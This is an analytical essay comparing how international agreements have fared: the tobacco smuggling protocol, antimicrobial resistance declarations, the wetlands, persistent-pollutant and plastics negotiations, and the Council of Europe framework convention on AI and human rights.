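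The best-known figures for the European Union come from studies that Philip Morris commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG. The studies estimated that about 8 per cent of cigarettes were illicit in 2019, when tracking began, and about 9 per cent in 2024. Because the increase is small, and prices and smuggling routes also changed in those years, the figures do not show that tracking failed, but they do not suggest a large success either.

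Industry-funded figures also need to be treated with care, because companies use high estimates of smuggling to argue against tobacco taxes. In Warsaw in 2011, the economists Michal Stoklosa and Hana Ross collected discarded packs and found that 15.6 per cent lacked Polish tax stamps. In a separate survey of smokers, the share was 14.6 per cent. The industry's estimate for the city was 22.9 per cent. Even the lower figures include packs that travellers had bought legally abroad. Industry estimates may be more or less accurate elsewhere, but the gap in Warsaw is large enough to change an argument about tax. The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, an advocacy project, advises governments not to use industry data to justify lower taxes.

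So far, there is no good evidence that the protocol has reduced illicit trade. Unique codes could eventually improve the evidence, because if nearly all legal packs carry them, researchers can tell legal from illicit discarded packs much more reliably.

### The November 2025 meeting

The protocol has its own governing body, the Meeting of the Parties, which met in Geneva from 24 to 26 November 2025. Tobacco Reporter's *Geneva Meeting Boosts Action Against Illicit Tobacco* counts 60 parties in attendance. They took several decisions, mostly to gather information:

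- A new working group will study how parties can cooperate better in investigating and prosecuting offences.
- Another will consider whether governments can control materials essential to making cigarettes. The Meeting of the Parties' *Evidence-based research (Article 6.5 of the Protocol)* (2025) also notes that most of the parties consulted did not see duty-free sales as a significant source of illicit tobacco.
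- The secretariat will survey existing data on seizures with the World Customs Organization and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The Meeting of the Parties' *Information sharing in relation to seizures by individual Parties* (2025) points out that drugs and illegal wildlife already have international systems for sharing such data.

Tobacco Asia's *COP11, MOP4 Prioritize Regulation and Enforcement* reported that the parties backed higher licensing fees, but the Meeting of the Parties' *First report of Committee A* (2025) only invites them to continue efforts to monitor and collect whatever fees they charge.

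The budget is small for a system meant to cover the world. The Meeting of the Parties' *Workplan and Budget for the financial period 2026–2027* (2025) provides about $9.4 million over two years, of which $5 million comes from compulsory contributions and the rest depends on donations. It allocates $150,000 to maintain the interim focal point and $200,000 to help at least 20 poorer countries build tracking systems, which is at most $10,000 each on average. Several parties had told the secretariat that lack of money and equipment was holding them back.

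### The cost of a separate membership

The protocol made the convention's duties more specific, and some parties have since introduced tracking systems. But each member of the convention had to decide separately whether to join the protocol, and three-fifths have not joined.

Low membership is especially damaging to this protocol because a pack cannot be traced once it enters a country that keeps no records or will not share them. The protocol also puts little pressure on countries outside it. Parties must require codes on the cigarettes they import, which affects legal exporters, but the protocol has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties.

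The parties also cannot tighten the rules quickly. An amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of them have accepted it, and it applies only to those that have accepted it. Changes to technical annexes follow the same procedure, whereas the ozone treaties have an opt-out rule that makes annexes easier to update. With 73 parties, 49 would have to accept even a technical change before it applied to any of them.

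## Antimicrobial resistance: declarations instead of a treaty

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of bacteria, fungi and other microbes to survive the medicines meant to kill them. Governments have called it a global threat for more than a decade but have never negotiated a treaty on it. They have adopted two action plans and two United Nations political declarations, which state intentions and create no legal obligation. AMR therefore gives some idea of what happens when governments skip the framework convention.

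### A resource that wears out with use

Each course of antibiotics kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones with less competition. The survivors multiply, and travellers, animals and food carry them across borders. In *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons*, Rogers Van Katwyk, Giubilini and colleagues (2020) describe the effectiveness of these drugs as a common resource. The patient or farmer who uses a drug gets the benefit, while everyone shares the loss when it stops working.

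The latest global study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), estimates that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were "attributable" to resistant bacteria and 4.71 million were "associated" with them. Attributable deaths are those that would not have happened if drugs could have treated the same infections. Associated deaths are those that would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. For example, if 100 patients have a resistant infection and 40 die of it, but 30 would have died even if the infection had been treatable, all 40 deaths are associated with resistance and 10 are attributable to it.

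The 95 per cent uncertainty ranges, 1.00–1.28 million and 4.23–5.19 million, are fairly narrow given that the researchers had to model every country, including those with no data. In Nigeria, a study of 302 laboratories found only 7.3 per cent fully ready to track resistance, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Admits Gaps in Tracking Drug-Resistant Infections*.

Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 or over. As populations age, Naghavi and colleagues expect deaths attributable to resistance to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050, far below the 10 million that a widely cited British review projected in 2014.

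### What governments agreed

In 2015 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a Global Action Plan and asked every country to write its own plan by 2017. The United Nations General Assembly followed in 2016 with a political declaration that had no numerical targets. Its second declaration, in September 2024, set several targets for 2030. allAfrica's *Nigeria to Host Landmark Global AMR Summit Amid Rising Drug Resistance Concerns* reports the target for deaths, and Tribune Online's *Africa seeks increased funding to tackle antimicrobial resistance* reports the target for funding. The latest figures on funding and testing come from a survey reported in WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

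| Goal for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent fewer deaths associated with resistance than in 2019 (4.95 million) | 4.71 million in 2021 |
| Funded national plans in at least 60 per cent of countries | 22 per cent report both the necessary funding and full implementation |
| Comprehensive testing for resistant bacteria and fungi in 80 per cent of countries | 36 per cent report a national reference laboratory equipped for it |

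Governments will struggle to tell whether they have met the first goal. A 10 per cent cut would bring deaths to about 4.46 million, and the uncertainty range for 2021 includes both that figure and the 2019 baseline. Estimated deaths had already fallen nearly halfway to the target by 2021, three years before governments set it. But the 2019 and 2021 estimates come from different studies, and Naghavi and colleagues found that infectious diseases other than COVID-19 declined notably in 2020 and 2021.

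Negotiators also removed a target for farming from the 2024 declaration. An early draft called for cutting the quantity of antimicrobials used in farming and food production by at least 30 per cent by 2030, but governments agreed only to strive to reduce it "meaningfully". Researchers writing in *The Lancet* that year had proposed three goals: 10 per cent fewer deaths, 20 per cent less inappropriate use in people and 30 per cent less in animals. Governments adopted the first, which does not require any particular doctor, farmer or company to change anything.

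The declaration also revived an advisory group's 2019 recommendation for an independent scientific panel. It invited WHO, UNEP, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) to set up the panel in 2025. South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) gave 10 December 2025 as the expected launch date. The event that day only served to "advance discussions", according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*. In November 2026, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) still said the four organisations would establish the panel "later this year".

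Part of the difficulty was deciding how much control governments should have over the panel. The first draft gave it intergovernmental features like those of the IPCC, the climate panel. ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, objected in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the General Assembly had asked for an independent body. The next draft left decisions to 30 independent experts and reduced governments' direct involvement. Experts working alone can write blunter findings, but governments can more easily ignore findings they had no part in. Funding is also unsettled. Under the declaration, the four organisations were to use "existing resources", and Poirier (2026), in *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance*, lists sustainable funding among the foundations the panel still needs.

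In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted an updated action plan for 2026–2036. Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance* reports that the plan emphasises the links between human, animal, plant and environmental health. A ministerial conference in Abuja to follow up on the 2024 declaration was postponed from June to 6–8 December 2026. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the conference's draft "Abuja Compact" asks governments to recommit to the 2024 goals.

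### Many plans, little money

By 2026, 173 countries had told WHO in a survey that they had developed national plans, up from 79 in 2017. This is the clearest result of the 2015 action plan, although governments assess themselves and nobody independently checks most of the answers. Only 63 per cent reported having guidelines on the appropriate use of antimicrobials, and just over half had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance.

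Funding may be worse than the 22 per cent in WHO's survey suggests. Fletcher reports that the draft Abuja Compact describes only about 10 per cent of national plans as adequately financed. Nigeria completed 44 per cent of the activities in its first plan (2017–2022), according to allAfrica's *Govt Adopts National E-Pharmacy Policy to Curb Drug Misuse, Self-Medication* (2026). Ghana improved its laboratories and surveillance with help from the Fleming Fund, a British aid programme. That grant has ended, and Ghanaian Times' *Ghana steps up efforts to combat antimicrobial resistance* (2026) reports that the health ministry intends to include priority work in its own budget, "subject to available resources".

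The plans have not produced a visible global fall in antibiotic use by people. *Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023* (Klein et al., 2024) found that consumption in 67 countries rose by about 16 per cent over that period. By contrast, WOAH reported that use in animals, relative to their total weight, fell by 5 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Resistance is still growing. WHO's 2025 surveillance report found that it increased between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacteria and antibiotics that WHO tracks. About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant in 2023.

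Use and resistance might have risen faster without the plans, so these trends do not prove that the plans failed. Higher consumption can even be an improvement where people used to die for lack of antibiotics. But Fletcher cites an August 2026 study that found persistent overuse in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data, so better access is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

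### The case for a treaty

In *An international legal framework to address antimicrobial resistance* (2015), the legal scholars Steven Hoffman and Kevin Outterson, the health researcher John-Arne Røttingen and several colleagues called for a binding agreement. They argued that governments must pursue access, conservation and innovation together. Giving more people antibiotics without controlling their use speeds up resistance. Controlling use alone can leave poor patients without treatment and shrinks the market for new drugs. Without conservation, new drugs will lose their effectiveness as the old ones did, and without measures to widen access, many people will never be able to afford them.

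A treaty could link the three in what *Governing the Global Antimicrobial Commons* calls a "grand bargain". Poor countries might accept limits on selling antibiotics without a prescription if rich ones paid for laboratories and clean water. Rich countries might fund new drugs more readily if others agreed not to waste them. Each provision could leave some governments worse off, but the whole package would benefit all of them. Declarations suit such an exchange poorly because they give a government that does its part little assurance that the others will do theirs.

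Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues, who include Hoffman, based their proposal on the Paris Agreement. Each government would write its own plan towards a shared goal, report on the results and submit a stronger plan every five years. They reject identical duties because countries contribute to resistance differently and vary in their means of responding. A Kyoto-style division into rich and poor countries would not work well either, since overuse also depends on disease, regulation and health systems.

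A 2020 comparison of the Paris Agreement with existing efforts on antimicrobial resistance found some of the parts already in place. Countries had national plans, and international organisations surveyed them. But governments had no common goal, scientific stocktake, formal annual meeting or rule requiring stronger plans, and nothing was legally binding. Governments have since agreed on a goal for reducing deaths and begun work on a scientific panel, both without a treaty. A treaty would now mainly add a duty to strengthen national plans and a permanent meeting of the parties.

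Those additions may not achieve much. The Paris pledges have become stronger only slowly, even with a rule that each should go further than the last. Hoffman himself led the 2019 study that found no significant global change in cigarette consumption after the tobacco convention. The proposed grand bargain is more persuasive because it would give governments something in return for acting, but it would be much harder to negotiate than a set of plans that each government chooses for itself.

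### Why governments have not negotiated one

The goals of access, conservation and innovation conflict, especially for drug companies. A company that develops an antibiotic normally earns money by selling it widely, while doctors want to keep it in reserve. Governments can avoid this problem by paying a fixed annual fee for access to the drug regardless of how much they use, as the United Kingdom has done. The conflict makes a treaty harder to write, but it only partly explains why there isn't one, because it is also the reason supporters want a package deal covering all three goals.

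Poor countries' need for more antibiotics rules out the simplest kind of treaty, a global cap on antibiotic use that tightens over time. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and improved access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, and that new drugs against one major group of bacteria would prevent about 11 million deaths from resistance. The two figures may not be comparable, because better care also helps patients whose infections are not resistant. Still, developing countries have good reason to resist a treaty that regulates every antibiotic as a pollutant. Their need for access is compatible with plans that each country chooses for itself, or with a treaty aimed only at wasteful uses, such as speeding up the growth of healthy animals.

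Farming interests better explain what governments left out of the 2024 declaration. Farm animals receive most of the world's antimicrobials by weight, and negotiators removed the target that applied to farms. Livestock producers had a reason to oppose it, although developing countries that are expanding their herds may have objected too. Large cuts in farm use are possible, since sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals in 25 European countries fell by about half between 2011 and 2022, helped by European Union law that binds farmers and vets directly.

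The division of responsibility among four organisations has slowed the work, and the panel's missed deadline is probably one example. WHO can sponsor treaties but has no authority over farms, while FAO and WOAH deal with agriculture and animals. Governments could avoid this problem by negotiating under the United Nations, as they did for climate change, so the division would probably not have stopped a treaty if powerful states had wanted one.

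The lack of a single measure also matters less than it might seem. Climate negotiators can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no common unit for resistance in hospitals, farms and rivers. Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues thought that agreeing on a global goal might be the most important challenge for a treaty. Governments agreed on a goal in 2024 but did not start treaty talks. They had already adopted the tobacco convention without a global target for smoking.

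The last common explanation is treaty fatigue. *Making Use of Existing International Legal Mechanisms* notes that global health treaties need political effort and money that have rarely been available, and suggests relying partly on existing laws and institutions. One example is the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards that has influence in trade disputes and includes a code of practice on resistance. Fatigue may have discouraged a treaty on resistance during the Pandemic Agreement negotiations, but those began only in 2021, six years after Hoffman and his colleagues made their proposal.

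### The treaty they negotiated instead

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement is designed to be legally binding and covers how countries prevent and respond to pandemics. Its negotiators faced many of the supposed obstacles to a treaty on antimicrobial resistance. Rich and poor countries disagreed about access to medicines and rewards for companies, the subject involved both animals and people, and governments had no single number to measure preparedness.

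The most obvious difference was COVID-19, which had just killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy. Antimicrobial resistance has caused no comparable shock. Hospitals record its victims as cases of pneumonia or sepsis, and their families may never learn that a drug failed. Nigeria's health minister, Muhammad Pate, calls it a "hidden pandemic" for this reason. Low visibility probably explains the lack of a treaty better than any technical obstacle does, because leaders have little reason to confront farmers or spend money on other countries' laboratories over a problem few people see.

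Even after COVID-19, governments could not agree in time on the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and left it to an annex. Under this system, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would make vaccines, tests and treatments available in return. In a pandemic, these manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production, at least half of it as donations.

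The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) is still unfinished. Negotiators missed the deadline of the May 2026 Assembly and received another year. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries wanted to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries feared that they would then have no way to make companies share the benefits of the data they provided. In September 2026 delegates discussed laboratories and databases without reaching consensus, although Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that their positions were converging. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

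States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026), so it still bound nobody a year and a half after its adoption. This reverses the usual order, in which states join a framework convention first and negotiate its protocols later. Making everyone wait protects developing countries, which might otherwise accept new surveillance duties and never receive the promised benefits. But it also lets a dispute over one part delay all the others.

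The agreement does little about resistance in any case. It mentions resistant pathogens among the risks that countries should address through prevention and surveillance, but sets no targets for antibiotic use. The annex would add little, because its draft definition, which Ramakrishnan quotes, covers pathogens with the potential for "sustained transmission in humans" and for causing a pandemic emergency. A highly contagious resistant strain might qualify, but most of the resistant bacteria that now kill hospital patients probably would not.

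### Have declarations done worse than weak treaties?

The 2015 action plan is now eleven years old. The major framework conventions had reached very different points at that age.

| First instrument | Position eleven years later |
|---|---|
| Acid rain convention, 1979 | Three protocols, two of them with emission limits |
| Ozone convention, 1985 | A protocol in force, and a CFC phase-out due that year in developed countries |
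| Climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol adopted but not in force |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Smuggling protocol adopted but not in force |
| Action plan on resistance, 2015 | No binding agreement; 173 national plans, few fully funded; global goals for 2030 |

Declarations have clearly produced less than the two air pollution conventions. The gap with the climate and tobacco conventions is smaller. By 2014, 28 per cent of the countries that Gravely and colleagues studied met WHO's highest standard on smoke-free places. That is not far above the 22 per cent of countries that report funded and fully implemented plans on resistance. But WHO judged the tobacco laws against a common standard, while governments graded their own resistance plans. The tobacco convention also helped governments defend their tobacco laws in court.

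The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a treaty. Governments may choose declarations for problems on which they are already deadlocked, so a convention on resistance might have had little substance. A legal duty to report also does not guarantee that countries will do so. In 2026, 183 countries, or 94 per cent of WHO's members, completed the voluntary survey on resistance, while a third of the parties required to report under the tobacco smuggling protocol in 2025 failed to do so.

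A convention would probably have helped most by requiring governments to meet more often, with the power to strengthen the rules. WHO's members have usually returned to antimicrobial resistance about every three years, and eight years passed between the two United Nations declarations. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, meet every year and can tighten their limits each time.

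## Wetlands, chemicals and plastics: three other outcomes

Regular meetings do not by themselves make a treaty stricter. The parties to the 1971 Ramsar Convention on wetlands have met roughly every three years since 1980 and have added hardly any binding duties. By contrast, the parties to the 2001 Stockholm Convention, which covers long-lasting toxic chemicals, have tripled the number of chemicals it lists. In the plastics treaty talks that began in 2022, many governments have rejected a weak text that might be hard to strengthen later.

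### The wetlands treaty that stayed shallow

Under the Ramsar Convention, each party must put at least one wetland in its territory on an international list. Article 3 also obliges parties to plan in a way that promotes the conservation of listed sites and, "as far as possible", the wise use of other wetlands. This duty is hard to breach, because a government can promote conservation in its plans and still let a developer drain a marsh. Sachs slightly understates the parties' duties by saying that, beyond listing, the treaty encourages them to take an inventory of their wetlands and report on it but does not require them to conserve any wetland, even a listed one.

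Sachs concludes that compliance has been high but the effect on national policy negligible. His claim that most parties did the minimum by listing a single wetland now looks doubtful. About 170 parties have listed more than 2,500 sites, an average of nearly 15 each, although the United Kingdom and Mexico account for about 300 of them.

The binding duties in the Ramsar Convention on wetlands have barely changed since 1971. The original text contained no amendment procedure, so the parties had to adopt a protocol in 1982 to create one. The amendments they adopted in 1987 dealt mainly with the powers and funding of the treaty's own institutions. Since then, the parties have worked mostly through resolutions and guidance, including on what "wise use" means.

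That guidance may have had some influence. *Global Wetland Outlook 2025*, a report published by the convention's secretariat, notes that 66 per cent of countries have national targets for restoring wetlands (Robertson, Fennessy and colleagues, 2025). But only a few are restoring them on a large scale, and a separate global agreement on biodiversity may have influenced the targets as much as the guidance did.

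The report estimates that the world has lost 411 million hectares of wetland since about 1970, or 22 per cent. Nobody measured the 1970 total directly. Robertson and colleagues took the present area of each type of wetland and worked backwards using published rates of loss. For inland marshes and swamps, they assumed 462 million hectares today and an annual loss equal to 0.77 per cent of that area:

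462 million × 0.0077 × 50 years ≈ 178 million hectares lost

But 462 million is the midpoint of estimates ranging from 205 to 718 million. At the same rate of loss, those extremes would give totals of 79 and 276 million hectares. Every natural wetland type examined has shrunk, so the direction is clear, but the total is only a rough estimate.

Wetlands might have disappeared faster without the treaty, so we can't tell from the global loss whether it worked. Comparing listed sites with other wetlands is more useful. The table gives the share of countries reporting each trend.

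| Trend reported by governments | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wetlands in general deteriorating | 31.8% | 41.5% |
| Listed sites deteriorating | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Wetlands in general improving | 22.7% | 14.4% |
| Listed sites improving | 31.2% | 20.3% |

Listed sites did better in both years, and reports of deterioration barely rose for them, compared with a rise of almost ten percentage points for wetlands in general. Listing may protect a site, but governments may also list wetlands they were already protecting. Governments grade their own wetlands, and one that lists an existing national park will probably report a healthy site whether or not the listing changed anything.

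"Negligible" is therefore too strong for the evidence, but "shallow" is fair, because after more than fifty years the convention still does not specify how much wetland any party must keep.

### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly, build up in living tissue, travel long distances and cause harm. It began with twelve, including the pesticide DDT, industrial chemicals called PCBs, and dioxins, which form by accident when waste burns. Sachs notes that most parties had already banned these "dirty dozen" chemicals at home. The first obligations therefore required little change from most parties, but the treaty included a procedure for adding more chemicals.

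Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) describes the scientific stages. With the treaty's rules on decisions, the full sequence is:

1. A party nominates a chemical.
2. A committee of 31 experts, nominated by governments from all regions, checks whether there is evidence that the chemical persists, accumulates, travels and causes harm.
3. If so, the committee writes a risk profile, which assesses whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough harm to justify global action.
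4. The committee then examines possible controls and their social and economic effects, and recommends whether to list the chemical and which uses to exempt.
5. The COP decides whether parties must eliminate the chemical, restrict it, or reduce accidental releases. It seeks consensus first, but three-fourths of the parties voting can decide as a last resort.
6. One year after official notice, the listing binds every party that has not opted out in writing.

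A few parties declared when they joined that a new listing would bind them only if they ratified it. Canada is one, and a plan published by Environment and Climate Change Canada (2023) covers five "newly ratified listings".

The procedure takes years, mostly because of the scientific review. According to Defra's *Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) policy information*, a British government page, the committee accepted the initial evidence on medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible, in January 2022. In October 2023 it adopted its evaluation of possible controls but asked for more work on the chemicals' identity. Earth Negotiations Bulletin dates its recommendation to list them to September 2024, and the Defra page dates the COP's decision to list them to May 2025. A related group, the short-chain paraffins, was under committee review for ten years. Adjustments to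 the ozone treaty are much faster, but they apply only to chemicals already on its lists.

By the end of 2026 the Stockholm lists had 37 entries, three times the original number. Sachs writes that the parties added sixteen chemicals in 2009, but the committee had recommended only nine by then. The parties added another thirteen between 2011 and 2023, and three in May 2025. Some entries cover families of related compounds, so the lists cover many more than 37 chemicals.

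### Votes, exemptions and replacements

Opponents cannot always block a listing. The committee moved the pesticide endosulfan through its review by majority vote, and in 2015 the COP voted to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection. India, like Canada, is bound only by listings it ratifies, so the other parties could restrict the chemical among themselves but not impose the restriction on India.

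The case of another pesticide, chlorpyrifos, shows how much the voting rule can matter. In May 2025 governments agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention. Days later, largely the same governments failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, where adding a chemical requires consensus and there is no fallback to a vote. Rotterdam only requires countries to share information and respect one another's import decisions when they trade in hazardous chemicals. IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* reports that some delegates found the failure galling.

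The comparison is imperfect because opponents of the Stockholm listing had won concessions. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025) reports that the number of exempted uses rose from seven to 22 during the negotiations. At the same conference, the parties reopened their earlier listing of UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, to give aircraft makers an exemption. Frittelli Davies (2026), in *From Raincoats To Conveyor Belts*, says this exemption lasts until the end of 2030.

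The committee had not reviewed many of these exemptions. At the committee's next meeting, an observer from South Africa said the COP seemed to have undone the committee's work, and campaigners complained that governments had added exemptions "just in case". The Finnish member said instead that some countries had studied their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee made its recommendation, and that industries such as defence had not supplied information in time. Because of exemptions like these, a longer list of chemicals can exaggerate how much stricter the treaty has become.

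Companies can also switch to a similar chemical that is not yet on the list. The parties listed the flame retardant decaBDE in 2017. In 2026 Norway nominated another flame retardant, DBDPE, whose use had grown largely because manufacturers needed a replacement for decaBDE, according to National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*. The parties can list the replacement too, but only after another full review.

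The convention's *Second Effectiveness Evaluation of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* found that levels of many of these pollutants in people and the environment were low or falling. This is weak evidence of the treaty's effect because many countries had banned the original chemicals decades earlier, and substances that persist for years keep declining long after a ban. The evaluation also found that government reporting was limited.

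### Why governments refused a weak plastics treaty

In March 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on the full life cycle of plastic, including its production, design and disposal. Governments gave themselves about two years to negotiate it, but they have disagreed ever since on whether it should limit plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growth in production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit and prefer measures on waste.

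The dispute over voting began almost as early. Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* describes how Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged a rule that would have let a two-thirds majority decide when consensus failed. Delegates in Paris in 2023 spent two of their five negotiating days arguing about it. They effectively put the rule in brackets, as governments had done in the climate talks three decades earlier, and have never used it.

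In Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, the chair's draft still contained options on plastic production ranging from a global target to no article, and governments could not choose between them. In Geneva in August 2025, the chair offered a draft without an article on production. Many governments rejected it because they saw it as a treaty about waste. A revised version described current production as unsustainable but did not limit it, and it also failed to win consensus. Some oil producers also objected to the drafts.

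A supporter of framework conventions might say that these governments should have accepted the text and added production limits later. Whether that is good advice depends on the chance of adding them. Suppose a weak treaty is worth 1 to a government and a strong one is worth 10. If the weak treaty has a probability *p* of becoming strong, accepting it is worth 1 + 9*p*. If refusing it leaves a probability *q* of getting a strong treaty later, and otherwise nothing, refusing is worth 10*q*.

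- If *p* is 50 per cent, accepting is worth 5.5, so refusing makes sense only if *q* is above 55 per cent.
- If *p* is 5 per cent, accepting is worth 1.45, and refusing makes sense once *q* is above 14.5 per cent.

The sums leave out the harm done by delay, which favours accepting. If governments refuse, countries have no common rules in the meantime, even on waste, where they disagree less. The sums also treat the two probabilities as separate, although the states blocking a stronger treaty now would also block one later. Still, governments that wanted production limits had reason to think *p* was low, because opponents had already prevented voting in the talks and could try to do the same in the new treaty's COP.

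### The talks at the end of 2026

After the chair resigned, governments met for one day in February 2026 to elect a new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano. He has since held informal meetings with the heads of delegations. At the September meeting in Bangkok, which excluded observers and the press, 14 Pacific island states again asked for a treaty covering the full life cycle of plastics, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026).

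Cordano has also written an informal text, the "Aid to Negotiations". The August version put brackets around a statement that current levels of plastic production and consumption are unsustainable, according to Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*. The December revision added an article on the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* explains that the article gives delegates wording they could use to exclude the production of new plastic, or the level of production, from the treaty.

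For supporters of production limits, this option would be worse than a framework convention that covers the whole life cycle but sets no limits. Parties to such a convention could add a protocol on production later. If the convention's scope excludes production, opponents can argue that such a protocol has no place under it, and supporters might have to amend the convention first.

Cordano says the text is a way to bring governments together and that delegates can change it. In October he thought a deal was possible at the next formal session, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Environmental groups think the December text favours oil producers. The European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, so the main dispute from Geneva remains unresolved. At COP31 in November, governments also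 refused a climate text they considered too weak.

### Why only the chemicals lists grew

| | Route for adding duties | Typical cost of a step | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsar Convention | Amendments that each state must accept, or non-binding resolutions | Limits on farming, building and water use | No, but it can stay outside an amendment or ignore a resolution |
| Stockholm Convention | Listings that bind most parties unless they opt out | Replacing one chemical or family, with exemptions for difficult uses | No, but it can avoid being bound |
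| Plastics talks | None yet, because there is no treaty | Lower sales for oil and chemical companies, if the step limits production | In practice, a few determined states can |

Ramsar shows that vetoes do not explain every failure to adopt stricter rules. No single state could have blocked such rules, but the parties had no easy procedure for writing them, and each one would have restricted what governments could do with their own land. The Stockholm parties had an easier procedure and smaller decisions to make. Listing a chemical usually affects a limited number of manufacturers, many of whom have substitutes, and exemptions can reduce the cost further. Limits on plastic production would affect much larger industries at once, so opponents have more reason to use whatever blocking power the rules give them.

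Governments have meanwhile begun to regulate some of the chemicals in plastic through the Stockholm Convention. UV-328 and the medium-chain paraffins are plastic additives, and the two flame retardants nominated in 2026 are widely used in plastics. The parties can ban such additives one at a time, but they cannot use the convention to limit total plastic production.

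## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, but only the Union had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

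### What parties would have to do

The convention requires each party to apply its existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI systems, from their design to their retirement. It creates no new human rights. The explanatory report published with the text (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out what the drafters meant, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

- **Principles (Articles 7–13).** Parties must build seven principles into their own approach to AI, including transparency and oversight, accountability, privacy and non-discrimination.
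- **Remedies (Articles 14–15).** When an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to get information about it and complain to an authority. Where appropriate, people must also learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Risk and impact assessment (Article 16).** Parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The work starts early in a system's life and continues as the system and its uses change.
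- **Supervision (Article 26).** Each party must have an effective and independent way of checking compliance.

If a welfare office used an AI system to decide which claims to investigate, the convention would require the government to assess beforehand whether the system might discriminate, and to document its findings. A claimant who lost benefits could learn about the system's role in the decision and challenge it. But these remedies apply only if the system "significantly" affects human rights, and some only if it "substantially informed" the decision, terms that each government interprets for itself.

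Governments have similar discretion over bans. Under Article 16, each party decides which uses of AI it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It must assess whether those uses need a moratorium or ban, but it may choose a milder measure instead.

Many of the duties also require a party only to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. The convention may require no change from a country that already has strong rules on data protection, discrimination and AI, though it could require more from a country with few such rules.

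### Companies, security and research

Coverage of private companies was one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations. Article 3 applies the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, parties must "address risks and impacts". Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. The welfare office's software supplier would therefore be covered everywhere, while a bank using similar software to judge loan applications might face only a voluntary code.

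By late October 2026, only three signatories had filed a declaration on how they would deal with companies under the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems across the bloc. Ukraine chose other measures.

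*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises the convention's unclear coverage of companies because it makes the law less predictable in a field where companies do much of the work. The declarations should reduce this problem, but a company can learn almost nothing about what it will have to do from the phrase "other appropriate measures".

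The convention also has three exclusions:

- **National security.** Parties need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still comply with other international law. A system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for the civilian ones, and so does ordinary policing.
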